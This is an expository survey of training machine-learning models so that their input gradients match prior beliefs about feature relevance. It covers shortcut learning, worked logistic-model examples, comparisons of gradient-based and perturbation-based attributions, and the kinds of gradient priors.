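# Training models so that their input gradients match a prior

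## Input gradients, explanations and priors

An input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of a model's output with respect to its input features, evaluated at one input. Each entry gives the rate at which the output would change if that feature changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. Researchers use input gradients to explain single predictions, because a prediction is most sensitive to the pixels, words or measurements with large entries. Some also state a prior belief about which features should matter, for instance that the background of a photograph should not, and penalise the model during training wherever its gradients conflict with that belief. They want the model to rely on the intended features and to keep working when the accidental patterns in its training data are gone.

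### An accurate model with a dangerous rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict the probability of death for patients with pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one of the project's datasets, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived.) The researchers nevertheless decided against using the networks on patients. A less accurate system that learned readable rules had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

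In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained where the rule came from. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that acted on it would have sent home people who badly needed treatment. The project team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that one fault, but they worried because they had no way of knowing what other faults there were. So they chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but whose negative weight on asthma anyone could change by hand to zero or a positive value. Their worry was reasonable. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records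 of 14,199 of the patients, they found the asthma effect again. They also found a lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed.

The usual way to check a model is to hold back a random part of the data and measure accuracy on it. Here that check was misleading, because the held-back patients had passed through the same admission practice as the rest. The asthmatics among them had also gone to intensive care and done well, so a model with the asthma rule scores better on them than a model without it. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that the rule is right for an insurer forecasting deaths and costs, because the forecast takes the treatment as given, but wrong for deciding who gets the treatment. Caruana also argues that deleting the asthma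 column would not solve the problem, because other columns, such as wheezing, may carry part of the same information, and once the asthma column is gone nobody can inspect or correct what the model does with that information.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions of use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same sort, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer went with shape. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test on images from the same source cannot show which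 rule the network learned. Similarly, a photograph classifier may recognise cows well on grass but fail when one stands on a beach. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted shortcuts of increasing strength in image data. As the shortcuts got stronger, accuracy rose on similar data and fell on data with the shortcut scrambled, which made the ordinary test more misleading.

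### The input gradient of a two-feature model

The stars and moons reduce to a model small enough to work through by hand. Let x1 be a score for shape, positive for a star and negative for a moon. Let x2 be a score for position, positive in the corners where the training stars lie and negative in the other two. Shape is the core feature, the one that ought to decide the answer, and position is the shortcut. A logistic model turns the two scores into a probability p that the image shows a star:

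p = σ(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w1 and w2 and the offset b are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the chain rule gives the input gradient:

(∂p/∂x1, ∂p/∂x2) = p(1 − p) · (w1, w2)

If w1 = 1, w2 = 2 and b = 0, a training star with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 has a weighted sum of 3, so p is 0.953 and p(1 − p) is 0.045. The input gradient is (0.045, 0.090), which means the model is twice as sensitive to position as to shape at this image.

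Accuracy does not reveal this. Suppose x1 equals x2 in every training image. The weighted sum is then (w1 + w2)·x1 + b, so all models with the same b and the same w1 + w2 produce identical probabilities on the training images and on any test images made the same way. A model with weights 3 and 0, which ignores position, is one of them. The two models differ only on images where x1 and x2 differ, such as one with a star in a moon's corner.

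| Weights (w1, w2) | Image | (x1, x2) | p(star) | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Star in a star's corner | (1, 1) | 0.953 | (0.045, 0.090) |
| (3, 0) | Star in a star's corner | (1, 1) | 0.953 | (0.136, 0) |
| (1, 2) | Star in a moon's corner | (1, −1) | 0.269 | (0.197, 0.393) |
| (3, 0) | Star in a moon's corner | (1, −1) | 0.953 | (0.136, 0) |

The two models' input gradients already differ at the first image, where their predictions agree. This makes gradients appealing to anyone who has only training data to examine.

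The example also shows that the gradient of p is accurate only for very small changes in the input. Moving the star from its own corner to a moon's corner lowers x2 by 2. Extrapolating from the gradient at the first image gives a fall in p of 2 × 0.090, or 0.18, but p actually falls by 0.68, nearly four times as much. In a logistic model, differentiating the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), avoids this problem because the log-odds equal the weighted sum and so have the gradient (1, 2) at every input. Most neural networks have no such scale on which they become linear.

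Training uses a different gradient, called the parameter gradient. Training the logistic model means lowering a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The parameter gradient consists of the derivatives of this loss with respect to the two weights, (p − y)·x1 and (p − y)·x2, and the derivative with respect to b, where y is 1 for a star and 0 for a moon. It describes the effect of changing the weights while the image stays fixed, whereas the input gradient describes the effect of changing the image while the weights stay fixed. For the training star under weights (1, 2), both weight derivatives are −0.047, so a training step raises both weights by the same amount. Since x1 equals x2 in every training image, every later step also changes them equally, and the difference between them keeps its starting value. The ordinary loss therefore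 doesn't favour shape over position, and that preference has to come from somewhere else.

### Attributions, priors and masks

An attribution is a score for each input feature saying how much it matters to a prediction. Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that for text this usually means one score per token, which is a word or part of a word. One can compute the scores by deleting or replacing a token and measuring how the output changes, fitting a simple model to the behaviour around one input, averaging a token's contribution over many combinations of tokens, or taking gradients. The pair (0.045, 0.090) is a gradient attribution.

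A prior here is a statement, made before training, about what the gradients should be. For the stars and moons, it could be "position should not matter", which requires ∂p/∂x2 to be zero. For pneumonia, it could be "asthma should not lower the predicted risk", which requires the gradient entry for asthma to be zero or positive. The 1990s team would have enforced this second prior by editing the asthma weight in their logistic regression. Because a neural network has no single asthma weight to edit, the closest equivalent is to constrain its input gradient for every patient.

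People often supply a prior as a mask, which assigns 1 to features that should be irrelevant and 0 to features the prior leaves unconstrained. The mask for the two-feature model is (0, 1). A mask for an image has one entry per pixel. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) adds a small grey square to one corner of each training image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The square's shade depends on the digit. A mask for such an image can be 1 on the square and 0 elsewhere.

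A gradient constraint expresses the prior by requiring the input gradient at each input x to lie in a set C(x) of permitted values. In the two-feature model, C(x) is the set of all vectors whose second entry is zero. A gradient penalty is a soft version of the constraint. It adds a term to the training loss, such as a multiple of (∂p/∂x2)², that grows as the constraint is violated. Since p(1 − p) is never zero, ∂p/∂x2 can be zero only if w2 is zero. All models with w1 + w2 = 3 and b = 0 make the same predictions on the training images, but only the one with w1 = 3 and w2 = 0 satisfies the constraint.

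*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's "faithfulness", how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its "plausibility", how convincing people find it. For the model with weights 1 and 2, an explanation that gives all the credit to shape is plausible but unfaithful, while the input gradient, which gives position the larger share, is more faithful but less plausible. The paper's example is a judge who sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

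Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good, because people who could tell would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with human annotations also measures plausibility instead of faithfulness. This matters for gradient constraints because a mask is a human annotation, so a model trained to match it will tend to score well on that comparison whatever else training has changed. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and so loses something. The two-feature model fits this view, because its gradient ranks the two features correctly but badly understates the effect of a large change in position.

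### From explaining predictions to training on explanations

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) is among the earliest papers to use gradients to explain single decisions. Most earlier methods ranked features for a dataset as a whole. Baehrens and colleagues took the gradient of the class probability at one data point and called it an explanation vector. The sign of each entry shows which way the feature pushes the prediction, and the size shows how strongly. They tested the method on a model that predicts whether chemical compounds cause mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of ten substructures known to be toxic had positive gradients, and all five known to counteract toxicity had negative ones. Epoxides are generally toxic, but their gradients were just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained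 them. Chemists already knew steroids to be an exception, which a single ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden. Baehrens and colleagues also described a weakness of the method, which is that the gradient is zero where the probability peaks, even for a feature that decides the class.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. They reasoned that in a linear model, the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image it can be approximated by a linear function, its first-order Taylor expansion, whose weights are the input gradient. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, which they displayed as a "saliency map". The maps contained information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects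 in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had trained their network only on image labels, without object locations. They wrote in their conclusion that they planned to build the maps into training.

By then, researchers working on text had already trained models on another kind of explanation. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, noted that annotators give the right answer but not the reason for it. For 1,800 film reviews, one of the three researchers highlighted the phrases that justified calling the review positive or negative. They made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required a linear classifier to be less confident about each copy than about the original by a set margin. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking the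 phrases took most annotators about twice as long as giving the label alone. Zaidan and colleagues did not describe their method in terms of gradients, but the input gradient of a linear classifier's score is its weight vector, so requiring certain words to change the score also constrains the gradient.

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) uses a borrowed parable to illustrate the gap that such annotations fill. A father stands on a motorway bridge with his son and calls out whenever a sports car passes. The boy says he has understood, then calls out at an old red Volkswagen Beetle. All the sports cars had been red, and his father's labels had not explained what made them sports cars.

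Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had combined the two lines of work the year before by penalising a neural network's input gradients on masked features. They reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then making them match expert knowledge should also bring the model's behaviour closer to that knowledge.

The conditional holds exactly in the two-feature model, because the gradient fixes the ratio of the weights and the weights determine everything the model does. It is harder to establish for a deep network, because the gradient can differ at every input and the penalty applies only at the training inputs. Gradients might also describe ordinarily trained networks quite faithfully but stop doing so once training acts on them directly, if a network can satisfy the penalty by changing its gradients while still relying on the shortcut. Nine years after Ross and colleagues'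 paper, Dembinsky and colleagues still described it as unclear whether better agreement between explanations and human annotations means that a model has changed how it makes decisions. The case for gradient constraints depends on how reliably the conditional holds, for which models, and at which inputs.

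## Why gradients are treated as the standard form of explanation

Ross and colleagues constrained gradients, but one could constrain any other attribution instead. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by defining an explanation as any function g(h, x) that takes a model h and an input x and returns a vector, which the constraint requires to lie in a permitted set C(x). The paper's general theory covers every such function, but it works out how much a constraint helps only for the input gradient, which it calls a "canonical class" of explanations. Its brief justification is that gradient constraints can represent many notions of explanation, such as feature importance and ignoring spurious features. Other papers argue that gradients need no settings, are the best local linear description of a model, together determine the model, and take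 little compute.

### Explanations with and without settings

Every differentiable model has an input gradient at every input, and the user only has to choose which output to differentiate. Other methods require the user to choose more. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) perturbs an input many times, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple surrogate model, usually a linear one, to the results. The user has to decide how to perturb the input and how much weight to give distant perturbations. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input, and the user has to choose the baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image.

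LIME's explanation can change with its bandwidth, the setting that controls how fast the weight of a perturbed point falls with its distance from the original. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) applied the version of LIME for tabular data to the function 10x1 − 10x2, with eight further features that the function ignores. The gradient is 10 for the first feature and −10 for the second at every input. With a bandwidth of 1, LIME's coefficients for these two features were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished, although the function depends on both features equally.

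The gradient avoids this kind of accident only because differentiation makes the perturbation infinitely small. A perturbation that small works badly for some purposes. For example, when the star moved to a moon's corner, the gradient greatly underestimated the fall in probability.

### The link to LIME

For very small changes, no linear description does better than the gradient. The first-order Taylor expansion is

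f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + r(δ)

where the error r(δ) shrinks faster than the length of δ as δ goes to zero. If any other vector replaced ∇f(x), the error in some directions would shrink only in proportion to δ.

LIME also fits a linear model near x, and in a simplified version called C-LIME, the coefficients approach the gradient as the perturbations get smaller. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied this version in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. C-LIME draws perturbed inputs a from a normal distribution centred on x, with covariance matrix Σ, and fits the linear model by ordinary least squares. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients approach Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)). By Stein's lemma, an identity for normal distributions, this equals the average of ∇f(a) over the same distribution. That average is SmoothGrad, an existing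 explanation method designed to remove noise from gradient maps. On three datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that C-LIME and SmoothGrad agreed after as few as 100 perturbations. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that SmoothGrad converges to the plain gradient as the spread of the noise goes to zero.

The version of LIME that people usually run works differently on tabular data. It cuts each feature into bins, by default the quartiles of the training data, and records only whether a perturbed value falls in the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model is linear, each coefficient is on average proportional to the matching partial derivative, so a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient near zero. But the multiplier differs between features, which is why slopes of 10 and −10 became coefficients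 of 11.4 and −4.1. Shrinking the bandwidth doesn't recover the gradient either, because eventually all the points that carry weight lie in the same bins as the original, and the fitted model is a constant.

For images, LIME switches whole patches on and off. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) studies a text model built on attention, a mechanism that weights the words of a passage. It derives formulas for the LIME and gradient explanations of this model and finds that they share a leading term but otherwise differ considerably.

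In practice, LIME and input gradients often agree. On posts from internet newsgroups about atheism and Christianity, Ross and colleagues found that the words LIME picked out had similar weights under input gradients. The two methods disagreed on a dataset that joined four measurements of flowers to thirty of tumours. The network used the flower measurements, since removing them from the test data cut its accuracy from 92% to 81%. The gradients were large on those measurements, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

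### Other attributions computed from gradients

A model's gradients at all inputs in a connected domain determine the model up to an additive constant, because f(x) − f(x0) is the integral of the gradient along any path in the domain from x0 to x. If the domain consists of two separate regions, each region can have its own constant. The gradient at a single input does not determine the model's behaviour elsewhere.

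A gradient constraint has a clear meaning when it holds throughout a region. If ∂p/∂x2 is zero at every point of a rectangle, p does not depend on x2 there. But training can check the constraint at only finitely many points. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradients are uninformative about predictions if the model may be any differentiable function, but informative if its gradients and curvature are low.

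Several popular attributions are averages or multiples of the same gradients:

- SmoothGrad averages ∇f(x + ξ) over random noise ξ.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value, giving xi · ∂f/∂xi.
- Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, multiplies xi by the average of ∂f/∂xi over the points αx, as α runs from 0 to 1.

For the star-and-moon model with weights 1 and 2, they give the following scores for shape and position.

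| Method | Star in a star's corner, (1, 1) | Star in a moon's corner, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.045, 0.090) | (0.197, 0.393) |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 1 | (0.079, 0.159) | (0.132, 0.265) |
| Gradient-times-input | (0.045, 0.090) | (0.197, −0.393) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0.151, 0.302) | (0.231, −0.462) |

The integrated gradients add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. For the first image, they sum to 0.151 + 0.302 = 0.453, and p rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.953. In the second image, the position score x2 has a positive gradient but a negative contribution. Raising x2 would raise p, but its value of −1 lowers p.

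Han and colleagues showed that on a linear model the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, whereas the other two return each weight multiplied by its feature's value. A black pixel has the value zero, so its gradient-times-input is zero however strongly the model would react if the pixel became brighter. Penalizing that product during training therefore has no effect at black pixels, while penalizing the gradient still works there.

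### Expressing priors, and the cost of enforcing them

Many beliefs about features translate directly into sets of permitted gradients, as with the masks and the pneumonia prior. Pukdee and colleagues also give the example that feature 1 should have a larger gradient than feature 2, so C(x) is the set of vectors v with v1 > v2.

Beliefs about combinations of features are harder to express as a prior on gradients. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, gave each digit class in MNIST its own colour in the training images, then inverted the colours in the test images. Because a single pixel is enough to reveal a colour but a shape takes many, the natural prior is that pixels should matter only in groups. A gradient has one entry per pixel and none for groups.

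The practical argument for gradients is speed. On Decoy MNIST, a set of digits with grey squares in the corners, Ross and colleagues timed one explanation at 0.000045 seconds for gradients and 1.54 seconds for LIME, which is about 34,000 times slower. On the newsgroup posts, the times were 0.00052 and 2.59 seconds. They offer these figures only as a sense of scale, because they ran unoptimised code on a laptop and used different versions of LIME for different data. But LIME is slower in general because it evaluates the model at least once for every perturbed sample, while a gradient takes about as much computation as one prediction. This makes it feasible to explain every training example at every training step. The gradient of a smooth network is also differentiable in the parameters, so training can adjust the weights to reduce it.

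Training with a gradient penalty takes more computation than ordinary training because the optimiser needs the derivative of a derivative. In experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, computing parameter gradients took 2.5 times as long for a loss on input gradients as for the ordinary loss. They suggest that this kind of extra computation has kept explanation constraints from becoming more popular. Rieger and colleagues measured 11.2 seconds per pass through Decoy MNIST with a gradient penalty and 4.7 seconds without one.

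### Units, pixels, saturation and steps

The size of a gradient entry depends on the units of its feature. Suppose someone records the star's position in units a tenth as large. Then x2 becomes 10 instead of 1, and a weight of 0.2 instead of 2 gives the same predictions. But the gradient changes from (0.045, 0.090) to (0.045, 0.009), so shape now appears more important than position. A squared penalty on the position entry falls by a factor of 100, and Pukdee and colleagues' example constraint, v1 > v2, goes from violated to satisfied.

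Constraints that a gradient entry be zero, or have a certain sign, still hold after any change of units. This is a good reason to prefer masks and signs to constraints on relative size, unless the features share a natural unit, as the pixels of an image do. Gradient-times-input is also unaffected by a change of units, but it depends on where the scale's zero is, so temperatures in Celsius and in kelvin would give different scores.

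Features may also mean nothing to the person who has to state the prior. Ross and colleagues give individual pixels and the components of word2vec vectors as examples. Word2vec represents each word as a list of numbers, and nobody has a view on what the 40th number should do, so nobody can write a mask for it. Garreau and von Luxburg consider it an advantage that LIME explains predictions with far fewer and larger pieces, such as patches of an image. Masks over regions of pixels partly solve the problem for images, as long as the irrelevant object stays in a region that someone can outline.

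Gradients also vanish where the output saturates, meaning that it is so close to its limit that small changes in the input barely move it. For a star with x1 = 5 and x2 = 5, under weights 1 and 2, the weighted sum is 15, p is almost exactly 1, and the gradient's position entry is about 0.0000006. Changing x2 to −5 lowers p to 0.007. A penalty on the gradient of p would therefore be close to zero for this image, although position decides its classification. Integrated gradients, which also samples the line between the baseline and the image, gives 0.167 to shape and 0.333 to position. Differentiating the log-odds instead of p also avoids the problem in this model. Saturation is one reason Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients on irrelevant features but do not require large ones on relevant features, since even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from the decision boundary.

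Some models have no useful gradient. A decision tree compares features with thresholds and gives the same output to all inputs that pass the same tests. Its derivative is zero between thresholds and does not exist at them, so even a tree that relied entirely on a shortcut would meet a requirement of zero gradient at almost every input. LIME still produces coefficients for such models, but *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) uses its theory to account for artefacts in LIME's explanations of a tree. Discrete inputs cause a similar problem. Han and colleagues regard gradient methods as invalid for features that can only be 0 or 1, because there are no values in between. Text researchers usually differentiate with respect to the numbers that represent each word, which brings back the problem of features without meaning.

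### What researchers have constrained instead

Rieger and colleagues chose contextual decomposition partly because it can score groups of features, such as the pixels of a patch. At each layer, the method splits the signal into β, the part it assigns to the group, and γ, the rest. At the last layer, β and γ add up to the network's output scores. The training penalty is the distance between the group's importance, computed from β, and a target, which is zero for a group that should not matter. Training doesn't require second derivatives because the method computes β and γ in a forward pass, along with the prediction.

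They tested their contextual decomposition penalty on photographs of skin lesions. About half the benign images, and none of the malignant ones, contained a coloured patch. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for an ordinary network, 0.89 with their penalty and 0.75 with a gradient penalty. The 0.75 probably understates what gradients can do, because memory limits forced small batches and ruled out a wide search for good settings. On the coloured digits, an ordinary network and one with a gradient penalty each got 0.2% of the test images right. Contextual decomposition reached 31.0%, well above the 10% expected from guessing but far from solving the task. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty did slightly better, with 99.0% against 97.2%, and was faster, since contextual decomposition took 17.1 seconds per pass. Contextual decomposition saves time mainly when only the last layers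 of a network are retrained.

*Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) objects that input gradients treat the model as fixed. It constrains influence functions instead, a statistical tool that estimates how a fitted model would change if its training data changed slightly. The constraint can therefore account for how the data shape the model as well as how the finished model reacts to an input. The paper reports that this considerably reduced the time needed to correct a classifier and gave better explanations than input gradients.

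*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) puts a person in the training loop. The model predicts a label and displays an explanation, the person marks whatever the model wrongly treats as relevant, and training continues with the correction. With LIME, the corrections are counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but with the marked part randomised. This works for any model, including a decision tree. On clothing images with a decoy square in a corner, one counterexample per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as a gradient penalty. The similar results are not surprising, because for a linear classifier both counterexamples and the penalty push the weight on the randomised feature towards zero.

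Schramowski and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which differentiates the output with respect to the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels and produces a coarse map of important regions. Their network classified sugar beet leaves as diseased or healthy with 99% accuracy, but it identified the diseased ones by the nutrient gel under the leaf. A plant biologist marked the background as irrelevant, and the researchers penalised the gradients there. Accuracy on images with the original background fell to 95%. When they replaced the background of the test images with the average colour of the whole image, the corrected network scored 82% and the uncorrected one 50%.

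In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared these signals under the same conditions, using images of digits and clothing with decoy squares.

| What training constrained | Test accuracy, digits | Test accuracy, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% |
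| LIME, through counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| Nothing, but no squares in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% |

Input gradients did as well as any rival here, but the task suits them because the shortcut occupies a few known pixels. On skin images, none of the methods improved accuracy, and the influence-function constraint lowered it from 88.4% to 80.3%. Friedrich and colleagues also scored how far each kind of explanation pointed to the decoy square. After training with the gradient penalty on the digits, the score fell from 23.1% to zero for gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. Accuracy had fully recovered by then, so some of the remaining reliance on the square that LIME showed may not be real. Even so, a perfect score on the penalised explanation does not carry over to other explanations.

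### What "canonical" can mean

Han and colleagues proved a theorem which implies that no explanation of a nonlinear model is best for all purposes, so gradients cannot be the standard in that sense. They treat eight common methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, as linear approximations of a model over different neighbourhoods of an input. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the model and the class of linear functions.

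They also showed this with a network that predicts life expectancy from data on countries. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. Gradients and SmoothGrad identified unimportant features best when the alteration was continuous noise. LIME, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input did better when the features were set to zero.

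Many shortcuts resemble the second test more than the first, because a missing skin patch or a star in the wrong corner is a large change to the input. The gradient is canonical in a narrower, mathematical sense, because the model, its input features and the chosen output determine it completely, and several other attributions can be derived from it by averaging or multiplication. Its popularity as a training signal is due at least as much to convenience, since it is quick to compute and requiring it to be zero means the same thing in any units. Pukdee and colleagues leave the corresponding analysis of other explanations to future work, so their mathematical results do not show that constraining gradients helps more than constraining other explanations.

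## What a prior about gradients can require

With the input gradient as the explanation, the general requirement g(h, x) ∈ C(x) becomes ∇h(x) ∈ C(x), and stating a prior means choosing the permitted set C(x) for each input x. In Pukdee and colleagues' definition, a model satisfies the constraint only if this holds at every possible input. A prior that holds everywhere also limits what kind of function h can be, because the gradients along a line add up to the change in the output:

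h(b) − h(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇h(a + s(b − a)) · (b − a) ds

The table lists the main kinds of prior, where v is ∇h(x) and vi is its entry for feature i. The last column assumes that the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the domain, as it does in a box.

| Prior | Requirement on v | What follows if it holds everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Some features are irrelevant | vi = 0 for each masked feature i | h ignores the masked features |
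| A feature has a known sign | vi ≥ 0 | h never falls as feature i rises |
| One feature outranks another | v1 > v2 | h rises when feature 1 gains what feature 2 loses |
| Small changes have small effects | ‖v‖ ≤ τ | h changes by at most τ times the distance moved |
| A transformation is irrelevant | v · t(x) = 0, where t(x) is the direction of the transformation | h is constant along the transformation |
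| A teacher h′ has the right gradient | v = ∇h′(x) | h equals h′ plus a constant |
| A direction d changes the label | v = c·d for some c > 0 | h depends only on d · x |
| All features matter equally | v1 = v2 = v3 and so on | h depends only on the sum of the features |

### Zero on masked features

Ross and colleagues use a separate mask for each training example instead of one list of irrelevant features for the whole dataset. A single list works only for features that are irrelevant in every example. A given pixel may lie on a cow in one photograph and on the grass in another, so a single list would have to omit that pixel, even though it is irrelevant in the second photograph. Tabular data can have the same problem. For example, a hormone level may be relevant to a diagnosis only for pregnant patients.

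Masks that vary between inputs can express more than one mask shared by all inputs, but they imply less about the function. A feature masked for every input cannot affect the output at all. When masks vary, changing a masked feature is guaranteed to leave the output unchanged only as long as the mask still covers that feature.

Some shortcuts are not input features, so there is nothing to mask. For example, software that marks spoken English tests may reward candidates for talking fast or at length. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) points out that a penalty on individual features does not transfer to graders built on neural encoders, because they have no input for word count or speaking rate. One can still compute both from the recording and check how closely the marks follow them.

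### Why not require large gradients on relevant features?

Ross and colleagues do not require large gradients on relevant features, both because of saturation and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

Both reasons apply to the star-and-moon model with weights 3 and 0, which uses shape alone. At a star with a shape score of 1, the shape entry of the gradient is 0.136. At a much clearer star, with a score of 3 in both features, it is 0.0004, because p is already almost 1. If the entry had to be at least 0.1, the second prediction would count as a fault, although the model relies on shape in both cases. The rule also could not hold over more than 10 units of shape, because the probability would then rise by more than 1.

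A target gradient of zero has neither problem, but a penalty that only pushes gradients towards zero can fall because the model has become less sensitive to all its inputs. Even a constant function satisfies every mask. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) addresses this by penalising the ratio of the gradients on a graph's irrelevant nodes to the gradients on all its nodes. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged.

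### Signs, ranges and orderings

A sign prior requires the gradient with respect to one feature to keep the same sign, which makes the function monotone in that feature. For example, a prior could require that asthma, coded as 0 or 1, never lowers a pneumonia patient's predicted risk. To guarantee this, the prior must keep the gradient non-negative between 0 and 1 as well, even though no patient has those values, because a network could slope upwards at both 0 and 1 and still predict a lower risk at 1.

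Pukdee and colleagues also mention fixed ranges, where each entry of the gradient must lie between two limits. A sign prior is a range that starts at zero and has no upper limit. If a model of house prices must add 1,000 to 5,000 euros for each extra square metre of living space, a 20-square-metre extension must raise its prediction by 20,000 to 100,000 euros.

An ordering prior requires one entry of the input gradient to be larger than another, such as v1 > v2. Requiring a larger entry for living space than for garden means that the predicted price must rise whenever a square metre of garden becomes a square metre of house. Living space need not have the larger effect, because the ordering compares signed values. The entries −1 and −5 satisfy v1 > v2, although the second feature has five times the effect. A prior that requires feature 1 to have the larger effect must be |v1| > |v2|. Under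 this prior v1 can never be zero, so if it is continuous it can never change sign, and the function must be monotone in feature 1. A model of medical risk could not satisfy this for body temperature, because risk rises when temperature is either too high or too low.

### Small gradients everywhere

If the mask covers every feature, the prior is that small changes to the input should have small effects. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this idea in 1992 as double backpropagation. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) write its penalty as λ‖∇x H(y, ŷ)‖², where H is the training loss for the label y and the prediction ŷ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

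Double backpropagation penalizes the input gradient of the loss instead of the output. For the logistic model, this gradient is (p − y) · (w1, w2). With weights 1 and 2, it is (−0.047, −0.095) for a star in a star's corner, where the model is right, and (−0.731, −1.462) for a star in a moon's corner, where it is wrong. The penalty is therefore largest where the model is confident and wrong.

Ross and Doshi-Velez used the penalty against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. On three image datasets, penalised networks kept much more of their accuracy than other networks on examples designed to fool a different model. The penalised networks still seemed vulnerable to examples designed against them, and those examples also fooled all the other networks. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) penalised the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of all the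 outputs, and reported wider margins between classes and more resistance to both random and adversarial changes.

This prior doesn't specify which features matter, so it does little to prevent shortcuts. The star-and-moon models with w1 + w2 = 3 and b = 0 all fit the training images equally well, and the one with the smallest gradients has w1 = w2 = 1.5. It relies equally on shape and position, so it gives a star in a moon's corner a probability of one half of being a star.

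### No change along a transformation

*Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1992) uses the fact that a handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a slight rotation. Let s(α, x) be the image x rotated by the angle α. The tangent vector t(x) is the derivative of s(α, x) with respect to α at α = 0. The paper approximates it by rotating the image by a tiny angle, subtracting the original pixel by pixel, and dividing by the angle. The prior is that the model's output h(x) should not change in this direction, so ∇h(x) · t(x) should be 0.

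A mask is the special case where the direction changes only one feature. Tangent vectors can also describe many pixels changing together. A network with zero derivatives for horizontal and vertical shifts also has a zero derivative for diagonal ones, so six tangent vectors per image are enough to cover all small linear changes of coordinates, including shifts, rotations and changes of size.

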